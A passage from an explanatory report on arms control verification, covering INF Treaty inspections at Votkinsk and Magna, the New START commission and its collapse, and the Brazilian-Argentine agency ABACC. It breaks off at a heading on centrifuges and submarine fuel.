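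The host country built the permanent housing, and the inspecting country paid for it. The Soviets chose a site in West Jordan, Utah, about eight miles from the Magna plant. Their $1.6 million apartment complex had a swimming pool, a spa and a tennis court, and they moved in on 18 April 1989. The Americans had moved into dormitories beside the Votkinsk plant about two weeks earlier. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often discussed how the Americans were treating the Soviet team in Utah, so American commanders would fly to Magna to see for themselves before returning to Russia. Each government had a practical reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because its own inspectors were living in the other's country.

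### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The American X-ray machine, called CargoScan, caused the most serious trouble at either plant. The United States had always considered it essential, because inspectors could not distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 by measuring the outside of a railcar. But installing it took a year and a half. Soviet engineers built the foundations and a railway spur, and the Memorandum of Agreement set out the requirements. The Americans fitted the X-ray source in January 1990, then tested the machine and declared it ready.

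In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about how the Americans would store the X-ray machine's images on magnetic tape, how the two sides would run the machine together, and whether its X-rays were safe. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised the machine and the procedures for using it, but the Soviets did not accept this.

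On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. Peterson's inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused to move it to the scanner. The two sides agreed to put the railcar in a building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while officials in both capitals considered the problem.

On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away and that more would leave without a scan. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked to see inside the canister, and the Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left later that day, inspected by hand but not scanned. Writing in The Moscow Times, Lifflander (2015) called the episode a "rare low point" and said that the first railcar held an intercontinental missile, which the treaty allowed.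 The Americans had weaker evidence about the other two, because hand measurements could not settle the question CargoScan was built to answer.

Secretary of State James Baker then protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described this as probably the highest-level complaint yet about the INF Treaty, and suggested that the administration wanted to settle the matter quickly, before conservative critics could use this and another episode against the new arms treaties it hoped to sign that year.

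The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk to investigate and recommend a solution. George Look, who represented the US defence secretary on the Special Verification Commission, led the American group, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry led the Soviet group. They spent five days reviewing the machine's technical details and procedures with the people who worked at Votkinsk. The Americans accepted changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the memorandum, and the Soviets agreed that it could start operating. Harahan reports that the Americans were scanning railcars as they left the plant by the end of March.

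Specialists resolved the CargoScan dispute during a visit where they could examine the machine together, after ministers had made clear that it mattered. The commission had helped to write the rules for CargoScan, and one of its members took part in the settlement, but its delegations did not resolve the dispute at a session in Geneva. The dispute was also easier to resolve than the one over Krasnoyarsk, because both governments had already accepted that the machine would operate, and the Soviets could let it start without admitting that they had broken the treaty. Harahan only outlines the Soviet objections, so it is hard to judge whether they were sincere or meant to delay the scans.

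### The neighbours

The people of Magna seem to have had little say in the arrangement. In the week of the signing, *Utah Town's Residents Are Ready for the Russians* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that nobody in town, including the local spokesman for Hercules, knew where the inspectors would live, whether they would bring their families or exactly how they would work. None of the residents it quoted mentioned being consulted. Over the following months, American officials worked closely with Hercules, which trained all its employees in the treaty and in security precautions.

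Magna residents disagreed about what to expect. Terry Kinder, who ran a hardware store, applauded the treaty but thought the Russians were "sneaky" and planned to keep an eye on them. The druggist, Tom Dyches, was not too concerned and thought they might become good customers. A school principal said most of her pupils were excited, though some were afraid the visitors might plant bombs.

Officials worried more about spying. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, according to the Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper. The Los Angeles Times gave his concern some support in July 1988, when it reported, citing unnamed sources, that eight people with intelligence backgrounds had come off the Soviet lists of proposed personnel and that seven of them had been due to work at Magna.

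Some environmental groups worried instead about Utah's air, because the US Army planned to destroy Pershing II missiles by burning them in open pits at a depot near Magna. The Soviet inspectors at the plant gate were there to assure Moscow that the plant was not sending out banned missiles. They had no role in checking the burning, so local people who feared the smoke had to look elsewhere for protection.

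Utah residents still welcomed the inspectors warmly. Thirteen Magna schoolchildren met them at the airfield with a banner, and children had folded 1,000 paper cranes for them, according to the Deseret News' *Utah welcomes Soviet inspectors*. Two days later, ten of the inspectors watched the Fourth of July parade in nearby Murray. Ralph Goff, a reporter for the local Green Sheet, wrote that West Valley City already wanted Votkinsk as a sister city. The inspectors had temporary apartments in Salt Lake City, where their new neighbours held a barbecue for them that Wednesday. The Universe (1988), a student newspaper, photographed the barbecue.

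The On-Site Inspection Agency's office at Magna received many invitations for the Soviet inspectors, and the Soviet team chief chose which ones to accept. Agency staff drove the inspectors to each event and stayed with them. The inspectors could not visit private homes, a rule that restricted local residents as well as the Soviets. The Utah State Historical Society keeps ten folders of correspondence about these requests from 1988 to 1992. The correspondence is good evidence that many people wanted to meet the Soviets, but people who disliked having them there had little reason to write.

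The Americans had less freedom in Votkinsk, a city of 100,000 that was closed to foreigners. Sanders wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask permission a day ahead to leave. The hosts often refused, and sent an escort when they agreed. She still called her time there "the adventure of all adventures", and went to dinners with Soviet officials at a forest dacha and to an Easter service in the Orthodox church.

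The monitoring also brought some work to Votkinsk. Soviet engineers built the Americans' compound, and the Defence Ministry hired young women who had just graduated in languages to work at the site. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that some marriages followed, along with lasting friendships between American and Soviet officers. More than 200 people came to an open house when the compound opened in June 1989. The director of the missile plant told them that two governments had been rebuilt there "in miniature". But these accounts come mainly from Americans and Soviet officials, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary people in Votkinsk thought.

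Relations in Utah eased over time. At first the inspectors had to stay within 31 miles of their compound, but the United States later let them visit the state's national parks with an escort. West Jordan and Votkinsk became sister cities in April 1995, according to the Deseret News' *Sister cities sharing bond of brotherly love* (2001). Former inspectors continued to help the Americans who travelled there. Andelin (2024), in a history on West Jordan's website, recalls that the Russian military put up visiting delegations at the Defence Ministry's hotel in Moscow and drove them to their flights.

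The last Russian inspectors left Utah at the end of May 2001. By then Senator Hatch, who had been one of the doubters, was telling the Deseret News that their work had shown that "the ultimate measure of any treaty is verification". His change of tone is notable, but it is one politician's opinion.

The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* reported a nationwide survey from the time of the signing, in which nearly a quarter of Republicans and independents said they would vote for a Democratic president on this issue alone if conservative Republican senators blocked the treaty. That is strong support for the agreement, but the question did not ask how people would feel about foreign inspectors living nearby. The evidence from Magna and West Jordan suggests that many residents came to like the inspectors, but it does not show how many, or whether they also trusted the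 monitoring itself.

### The 9M729 missile

The short-notice inspections also ended in 2001, but the ban on missiles remained. Every year from 2014 to 2018, the State Department reported that Russia was violating it with a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States said it had given Moscow the names of the companies that made the missile and its launcher, the missile's flight-test history and the coordinates of the test sites. The US government identified the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia denied violating the treaty.

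The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017, but the two sides did not resolve the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the commission as a forum where the parties could "theoretically" resolve compliance questions, but it failed to resolve this one. It was in a weaker position than in 1990, when both sides knew which machine they were arguing about, their experts could inspect it together, and the Soviets could give way by switching it on. There were now no inspectors in place, and the commission, like its predecessor, could not establish the facts for itself. The two governments disagreed about what a missile could do, and if the American charge was right, Russia could comply only by giving up a new weapon.

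Continuing the old inspections would probably not have solved the problem of the 9M729. The Americans at Votkinsk had monitored one ballistic missile plant, and the 9M729 was a cruise missile. Short-notice inspections had covered only declared sites, so a country could comply with every inspection and still develop a banned missile elsewhere.

The commission might have tried a joint examination of the missile. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show it to American experts, and pointed to an older dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviets had "likely" broken that limit. Three years later the two governments agreed to let each other's experts measure a nuclear test on site, which helped them move past the dispute.

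The comparison is useful but not exact. Experts can measure the size of an explosion when it happens, but they cannot tell how far a missile can fly by looking at it on display. They could estimate its range from its size, engine and fuel capacity, but Russia would have had to reveal those details, and the United States would have had to accept the estimate. The commission could have arranged such an examination if both governments had wanted one, but it had no way to make them want it, so the main failure was the governments'.

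## New START: data exchange, inspections and a commission that stopped meeting

While Washington and Moscow argued about the 9M729, their inspectors were still visiting each other's long-range missile bases under New START. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Each country had seven years to come down to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

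The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the treaty counted the warheads each missile actually carried, and one warhead for each bomber. Satellite images can show how many silos there are, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore relied on regular data exchanges, which inspectors checked.

### Message centres, inspectors and a commission

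The two governments ran most of the system separately. Each had a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, in Washington and Moscow respectively, to send and receive notifications. The centres date from a 1987 agreement, and people who want a similar channel for AI incidents have used them as a model. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the centres were already exchanging data on missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads when New START's commission first met in spring 2011.

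As under the INF Treaty, each government also had its own inspectors, but under New START none of them lived at the other side's factories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, a summary and timeline by a US non-profit group, puts the quota at 18 inspections a year for each side. Up to ten could be at sites with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count the warheads on one missile, and up to eight at sites that held only non-deployed weapons. The parties also showed each other their weapons at exhibitions, which did not count towards the quota. In March 2011, for example, the Americans showed the Russians a B-1B bomber at an air base in Arizona.

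The negotiators modelled New START's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, closely on START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, whose five members could be slow to complete a decision. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), a republished US diplomatic cable, contains the text of the older commission's Agreement 56. American and Russian representatives signed that agreement in Geneva on 21 October 2009, but it still needed the consent of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Under New START, two signatures were enough because the treaty had only two parties.

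### From the factory gate to Geneva

Agreement 56 set out how to end American monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant, which START had also provided for. New START replaced the monitors with a requirement that each side notify the other within 48 hours after a missile or other treaty-limited weapon left a factory.

Suppose a new mobile missile leaves Votkinsk. The Moscow centre notifies the Washington centre. The missile carries a unique identifier, like a serial number, which US officials can enter in the treaty database. When the missile reaches a base, Russia reports its arrival, and US analysts can compare the notifications with their satellite images.

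Some months later the United States uses one of its inspections at that base. The team enters Russia at an agreed airport and travels to the site, where Russian escorts provide a site diagram and declare how many missiles are there. The inspectors can read the identifier on any non-deployed missile and check that canisters declared empty are empty. If the new missile is already on its launcher, they can choose it as the one whose warheads they count.

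If an identifier does not match anything in the database, the inspectors can ask for an explanation on the spot. If the answer does not satisfy them, they record an ambiguity in their report, and the Russians may add a clarification. The team leader and an escort sign two originals of the report, one for each government.

Washington then decides whether to pursue the matter. It can send a question through diplomats or the centres, put the matter on the commission's agenda and, if necessary, request a session. The two delegations may find that a clerk mistyped a number, or they may agree on a new procedure. If they can't agree, each government draws its own conclusion, as under the earlier treaties.

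Eighteen inspections a year are few for a force of several hundred missiles, but they are useful because Russia does not know in advance which base the Americans will choose. Inspectors could therefore find an unreported missile at any listed site but, as under the INF Treaty, could miss one that never goes near a listed site.

### What the commission could do

Part Six of the treaty's Protocol, a legally binding supplement to the main text, set the commission's rules. Like the Cold War commission of 1972, it had to meet at least twice a year, in Geneva unless the parties agreed otherwise, and either party could call a session. As under START, discussions were private and agreements were normally public.

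On paper, the New START commission had a broader mandate than the 1972 commission. It could "resolve" compliance questions, whereas the older body could only consider them. It could also settle whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. But both delegations had to agree to any resolution, so the power to "resolve" questions made little practical difference.

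The Bilateral Consultative Commission published eight agreements between 2012 and 2017. *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate the equipment for playing back its missile-test recordings. Others covered the purchase of that equipment and the use of tamper-detection seals on inspectors' radiation detectors. The inspecting side had to send the make and model of its sealing equipment in advance, and the host had 30 days to consent or give reasons for refusing.

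Agreement Number 5 shows how detailed the rules could be. When Russian inspectors counted the warheads on an American Trident II missile, the Americans placed a cover over the front section. The inspectors needed to know that the cover was in the same position as at a demonstration in 2005. The agreement required the Americans to measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor twice while the inspectors watched. The average had to be within three centimetres of 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 centimetres for another.

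The commissioners signed this agreement on 28 February 2014, while Russian forces were taking control of Crimea. In early March an anonymous Russian defence official said that Moscow would halt the inspections, but the White House said a few days later that it saw no reason for the tensions to interfere with the treaty. The commission continued to meet, and for several years the two governments kept technical work on nuclear weapons separate from a serious political conflict.

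### Missile-flight data and the role of legislatures

A missile in a test flight broadcasts telemetry, which is data about how it is performing. The treaty provided for the two sides to exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches each year, up to five each, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission had to choose the number. Its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set it at one launch by each party, and the published decisions for every year up to 2019 did the same.

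Each government chose which of its launches to share data from. Agreement Number 2 also limited the data to the part of the flight between ignition of the first-stage motor and, in a normal flight, the command to separate the section that releases the warheads. The other side could therefore learn how the missile flew but not how it released its warheads.

The treaty's Protocol originally required the parties to discuss telemetry in the first 65 days of each year. In October 2015 the commission extended that period to 120 days, and all the later decisions on telemetry came in April. This small change took effect when the two commissioners signed it, and neither the US Senate nor the Russian parliament had to vote.

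This power worried some Americans while the Senate was considering the treaty. In July 2010, *“New START” and Missile Defense* (Ford, 2010) called the treaty's effect on US missile defence a bigger political conflict than its effect on conventional long-range weapons, and discussed the commission as a possibly related matter. The commission could discuss in private what distinguished missile-defence interceptors from long-range missiles, so a senator might reasonably have feared that its delegates would accept limits on missile defence that the Senate had never approved.

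The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation addressed the constitutional question in its fact sheet that August, saying that the delegations could negotiate a real amendment in the commission but that it would need the Senate's consent like any other. As examples, the bureau said START's commission had used a similar power to agree on extra checks of missile dimensions, notices about rescheduled activities, and permission for diplomats to meet arriving inspectors.

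The published agreements suggest that New START's commission used the power modestly. Besides changing the dates for telemetry, it used the power twice, both times in 2017. One agreement revised the list of American radiation detectors and required inspectors to remove from the country any detector that turned out to measure more than neutrons. The other adjusted the reporting periods for 2018 so that one set of data would run up to 5 February, the day the treaty's limits took effect. None of these changes altered how many weapons either side could have.

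The arrangement still has a weakness, because the delegations themselves decided what counted as a substantive right. The telemetry decisions also show that a commission can settle important matters without any amendment. The Senate approved a treaty that allowed exchanges on up to five launches a year, and the two executive branches settled on one. Legislators who want more control over such choices could ask for a minimum in the treaty, or for a report each time the commission uses its discretion. A vote on every change would be hard to justify when some changes concern cables and instruction manuals.

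Legislators could also try to withhold money for the treaty. In May 2014 the House of Representatives approved an amendment that would have stopped the Defense Department from spending its 2015 funds on New START until Russia complied with other agreements, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Inspections still continued until 2020.

### What the governments knew and what the public knew

The U.S. Department of State's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) is a good example of a public notice. It gave the dates of the session, reported that the sides had discussed "practical issues", and announced a decision on the number of launches for the telemetry exchange, but omitted the number. It included a photograph of the two heads of delegation signing.

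An earlier notice was just as brief. RIA Novosti's *U.S.-Russia Commission Discusses New START Implementation* (2012) quoted the State Department's account of the fourth session, which again referred to practical issues. The commissioners had signed two agreements on the day the session ended. The texts eventually became public, but readers would have learned little from them about what either side had wanted or conceded.

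The treaty gave the governments far more than the public:

| Subject | What the governments received | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Locations, site diagrams and an identifier for each missile and bomber | Total numbers of warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers |
| Movements | Notifications of changes | Nothing, unless both governments agreed |
| Test flights | Data from one launch a year by the other side | The decision on how many launches to cover |
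| Inspections | Signed reports with measurements and photographs | Nothing, unless both governments agreed |
| Commission | The full discussion | Session dates, a line or two about the subject, and the agreements |

Each government could publish data about its own forces but needed agreement in the commission to publish data about the other side's. This rule protected real secrets, since a list of coordinates for every missile would help an attacker. It also meant that outside experts could not check a suspicious number against the inspection reports.

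The totals still let the public follow the main limits. In October 2017, the United States released figures that listed 1,561 deployed warheads for Russia, slightly above the ceiling that would take effect in February 2018. The figures for that February listed 1,444 for Russia and 1,350 for the United States, so readers who believed the two governments' numbers could see that both countries had met the deadline.

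There was some reason to believe them. In February 2019 President Donald Trump's under secretary for arms control, Andrea Thompson, said that both countries had complied with New START. Trump had called the treaty "bad" and "one-sided" in 2017, so his administration had no obvious motive to defend it. Thompson's judgment rested on secret information, but it is better evidence than praise from the officials who had negotiated the treaty.

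The commission had held sixteen sessions by October 2018. The commissioners signed another telemetry decision in Geneva in April 2019, and the delegations met again in October 2021, bringing the total to at least eighteen. If they also held the second session that the treaty required in 2019, the total is nineteen. If each side had used its full inspection quota from February 2011 to February 2020, it would have carried out 162 inspections.

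### How the system broke down

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic. The commission stopped meeting too. The two governments still agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed.

*U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the delegations met in Geneva from 5 to 14 October 2021. The State Department again announced only that they had discussed practical issues. The inspections did not resume. The two governments were also holding separate talks on what might follow New START and had just set up two working groups for them.

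For a time, the treaty's data exchange also survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The two governments published new force totals on 1 March and continued to send notifications. But on 8 August, Russia formally blocked inspections of its sites. It argued that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so only the Americans could have used their inspection rights. Because reciprocity was essential to the treaty, this was a serious objection if the obstacles were as Russia described them. It was also the kind of practical problem the commission existed to solve.

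The two sides arranged to meet in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December, with inspections among the main topics. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022) does not say why they chose Cairo. The most likely reason is that Switzerland had adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia earlier that year and Moscow no longer regarded it as neutral, while Egypt had not joined the sanctions. A seat in a third country is useful only while both parties accept that country as neutral, so the rule on Geneva sensibly allowed them to meet elsewhere.

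On 28 November, the day before the relocated meeting was due to start, Russia told the United States that it was postponing the session. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave both technical and political reasons, including the war, and said that arms control was not "immune" to other events. He insisted that the session was postponed, not cancelled, but it never took place. Either party had the right to call a session but no means of making the other attend.

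On 31 January 2023 the State Department announced that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections. Three weeks later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing "hostile Western actions". His foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the treaty's numerical limits and of creating a security environment that conflicted with the treaty's preamble. It said Russia could reverse the suspension if Washington showed political will and made an honest effort at de-escalation. Russia also promised to stay within the limits and to keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile test launches.

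Washington called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful" and denied breaking the limits. It said Russia had breached the treaty by refusing inspections, refusing to meet in the commission, and withholding data and notifications. In June 2023 it announced that, as countermeasures, it would withhold its own twice-yearly data, notifications about the status and location of its forces, and telemetry, and would suspend Russian inspections.

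Outsiders cannot easily judge the accusations about weapons numbers, because the evidence would be in conversion records and inspection reports. It is clearer that Russia first stopped the commission from meeting, since it withdrew from the Cairo session that the United States was ready to attend. That session might still not have restored the inspections, because Russia was by then openly linking arms control to the war.

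### Expiry and what remains

The treaty could not be extended again and expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous autumn to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same and avoided upsetting the balance of deterrence, for example by building up its missile defences. Trump called the idea "good", but his government never formally accepted it. He wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part.

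The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) described a last discussion in Abu Dhabi, where American and Russian negotiators were meeting about Ukraine. Axios had reported that they were considering an informal deal to observe the treaty's limits for at least six months. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension would have to be formal, and none followed.

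The two governments did agree in Abu Dhabi to resume a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021. Later that month, American and Russian officials met in Geneva to discuss a wider nuclear treaty, according to Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site relaying a Reuters report. The Americans planned to meet Chinese officials the next day.

These contacts did not lead to negotiations. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), cited a source who said that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 28 September Peskov said the talks should have begun "yesterday", since they would take a long time. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) noted that no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remained in force.

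In November the discussion became three-way. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way to communicate in a crisis. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported no concrete agreement on nuclear arms. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) thought China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations.

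In late 2026, the United States and Russia have no treaty inspections, no required exchange of force data and no commission where they can raise questions about either. Each still monitors the other with its national technical means, and the military dialogue agreed in Abu Dhabi gives their commanders a way to talk. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are older than New START, so its expiry did not abolish them. If Russia is keeping its 2023 promise to give notice of test launches, those notices are among the few routine nuclear messages that still pass between the two countries.

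## Brazil–Argentina and the two Koreas: joint nuclear control bodies founded within a year of each other

The commissions that Washington and Moscow created had no inspectors of their own, and the one for New START stopped working once Russia stopped attending. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil instead agreed to create a joint agency with a headquarters, a small staff and a list of inspectors. It has inspected both countries' nuclear plants every year since 1992. North and South Korea set up a joint commission in March 1992 to arrange inspections of each other's nuclear sites, but it met thirteen times that year without agreeing on any inspections.

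### Why the two presidents wanted an agency

Argentina and Brazil were old rivals, and by the early 1980s each was secretly developing the means to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators enrich the uranium further. Neither country belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others agree not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both governments considered this discriminatory, according to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018).

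In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime onto a site in the Amazon intended for nuclear tests. People once used lime to mask the smell of corpses, and *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) treats the gesture as a symbolic end to the pursuit of nuclear explosives. Two months later, at Foz do Iguaçu, Collor and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced a common system of nuclear accounting and the start of reciprocal inspections. The announcement was one of a series of joint declarations (timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*).

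The specialists who drafted the common system had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. Marco Marzo, later the agency's Secretary, recalled in an interview that they were surprised when the presidents wanted a separate organisation. The negotiators had realised that an anomaly could start a dispute between the two governments. If a Brazilian official found uranium missing from an Argentine plant and reported it to Brasília, Brazil would have to decide whether to accuse its neighbour. A joint agency that received the same report could first ask the plant for an explanation.

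The founders also wanted a buffer between their countries and the IAEA. Brazilians worried that foreign inspectors might steal industrial secrets. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared the new agency to cotton placed between two crystals to keep them from damaging each other.

The two countries signed their agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, and it entered into force on 12 December, after both congresses approved it. They promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and gave up even peaceful nuclear explosions, because nobody could distinguish a nuclear device for digging a canal from a bomb. The basic rules of the common accounting system are in an annex, which the countries can change only by amending the treaty, but the agency's commission can update the detailed procedures itself. According to Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues in *30 years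 of ABACC*, each plant also has its own manual specifying how the rules apply there.

### Four commissioners, twelve officers and a hundred inspectors

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC, from its initials in Spanish and Portuguese) has a four-member governing commission, with two members from each country. In 2022, each country's members were one official from its foreign ministry and one from its national nuclear authority (Dunlap, 2022, *ABACC to the future*).

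The secretariat in Rio de Janeiro does the daily work. It has six Argentine officers, six Brazilian officers and eleven support staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). An Argentine and a Brazilian hold the two highest posts, Secretary and Deputy Secretary, and swap them every year. Several of the departments below them also have one officer from each country. The yearly swap and a liaison office in Buenos Aires help offset any advantage Brazil might gain from hosting the headquarters.

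The agency calls up inspectors for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. For most of the year they work in the two countries' nuclear sectors. Each government nominates its own candidates, and the commission appoints them. Argentines inspect only Brazilian plants, and vice versa. At the end of 2024 the list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines. The agency had used 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines that year.

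This arrangement is cheap, and the inspectors know the technology. An Argentine who makes reactor fuel should notice if a Brazilian fuel plant is doing something odd. The rival's nationals also have the strongest motive to look carefully. But an inspector's career depends on an industry that both governments want to promote, which would worry anyone who suspected them of hiding something together.

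Dunlap puts the budget at about $5 million a year, which the two governments share equally. The annual report for 2024 doesn't give a figure. The number of inspections has been steady:

| Year | Inspections | Visits to check a plant's design |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 105 | 62 |
| 2020 | 114 | 70 |
| 2024 | 112 | 61 |
| 2025 | 119 | Not in the agency's online summary |

The figures for 2019 come from ABACC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) and those for 2025 from the agency's website. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports about 167 inspections and visits combined in 2023.

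Inspection effort varies more than the number of visits. In 2024 inspectors spent 543 working days at the plants, or about 1,200 including travel and preparation, up from 874 on the same basis in 2023. The increase came mainly from Brazil's Angra 2 power station, where inspectors had to be present almost constantly while workers moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September. This also helps explain why Brazil, with 25 facilities, took up more than twice as many inspector-days as Argentina, with 50.

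### From a plant's accounts to a finding

The operator of the reactor fuel factory in Resende, Brazil, records every batch of uranium that enters or leaves. Brazil's nuclear authority reports the totals to ABACC, which processed 579 such reports from Brazil and Argentina in 2024.

The agency's accounting unit works out how much uranium the factory should have by taking the last verified stock, adding what has arrived and subtracting what has left. If the factory had 40 tonnes, received 10 and shipped 12, the inspectors should find 38. They will never find exactly that, because scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, so they have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

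ABACC calls up a team of Argentine inspectors and briefs them in Rio on what the factory is doing and whether any earlier discrepancy is unresolved. They also collect seals, sampling flasks and instruments there. At the factory, they audit the books, count and weigh containers, and measure some of them with radiation detectors without opening them. They check that the seals are unbroken and review the camera recordings. They also take samples, which a laboratory in either country may analyse because ABACC has no laboratory of its own.

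The inspectors then write a report with their own conclusions. It has to be thorough because they soon return to their regular jobs. Officers in Rio evaluate it a second time and tell the Brazilian authority the result. They follow up any discrepancy immediately, giving priority to material that could be used in a weapon.

If the discrepancy remains, it can become an anomaly, which the secretariat must report to the commission. The commission informs the country concerned. If the commission finds that a country has broken the agreement, it informs both governments, and the offender must correct the breach. After a serious breach, the other country may suspend or end the agreement and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

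ABACC's secretariat reaches a conclusion on compliance every year, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk could record an ambiguity but left the verdict to Washington. For 2024, the executive summary reported "no evidence of non-compliance", while the Secretary's introduction said that both countries had complied with all the agreement's terms. The summary's wording is better because inspectors could still miss an undeclared plant.

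An alleged breach by one country would be a harder test, because the commission's two Argentines and two Brazilians could split evenly over it, with no neutral member to break the tie. There is no public record of ABACC making a finding against either government, and nobody knows how the commission would handle one.

### What the IAEA checks for itself

Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement in December 1991, which took effect in March 1994. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) gives the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in both countries. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and surveillance used to check whether anyone is diverting such material to weapons.

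Article 2 requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations, and to take account of how well ABACC's system works. Article 3 tells the two agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication. These duties conflict to some extent, since the easiest way to avoid duplication would be for the IAEA to accept ABACC's figures.

The two agencies share work and equipment but draw separate conclusions. They often inspect together, and by 2021 they had agreed on about forty sets of procedures for using the same equipment. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Sharing saves money and spares the plants separate visits from each agency, but a flaw in a shared camera could mislead both agencies.

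The IAEA's Board of Governors can also act if ABACC's own commission cannot agree. It can call on ABACC or either country to take urgent action. If the board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. Other disputes about the agreement can go to five arbitrators. ABACC and the two countries together choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four choose the fifth.

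Outsiders had a particular reason to want the IAEA to take its own measurements. Bandarra notes that observers in the United States and Western Europe at first feared that Brazil and Argentina might build a bomb together. Mutual inspection protects each country from the other, but it would not expose a joint programme, whereas an IAEA inspector with separate measurements might.

Many people doubted the Brazilian–Argentine system at first. The Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms*, written before the system was running, reported that the two countries were finding it difficult to set up independent inspections. Marzo recalled that IAEA inspectors doubted at first whether ABACC could do technical verification, and that it took three years to convince them.

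Opinion of ABACC later became more favourable. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, tightened its conditions for selling enrichment equipment. It generally required buyers to have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but it allowed a regional accounting arrangement like ABACC's as an interim alternative. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed the protocol. The exception was a practical sign of confidence in ABACC, though both countries belong to the group and could bargain over its rules. *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina* (Kassenova 2017), an outside assessment, calls ABACC's role in building confidence "indispensable".

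Outsiders mostly treat ABACC as competent. It is less clear that they treat it as independent, because the four-party agreement lets them rely on the IAEA's conclusion instead if they distrust an agency that the two inspected governments own and pay for.

### Shielded centrifuges and submarine fuel

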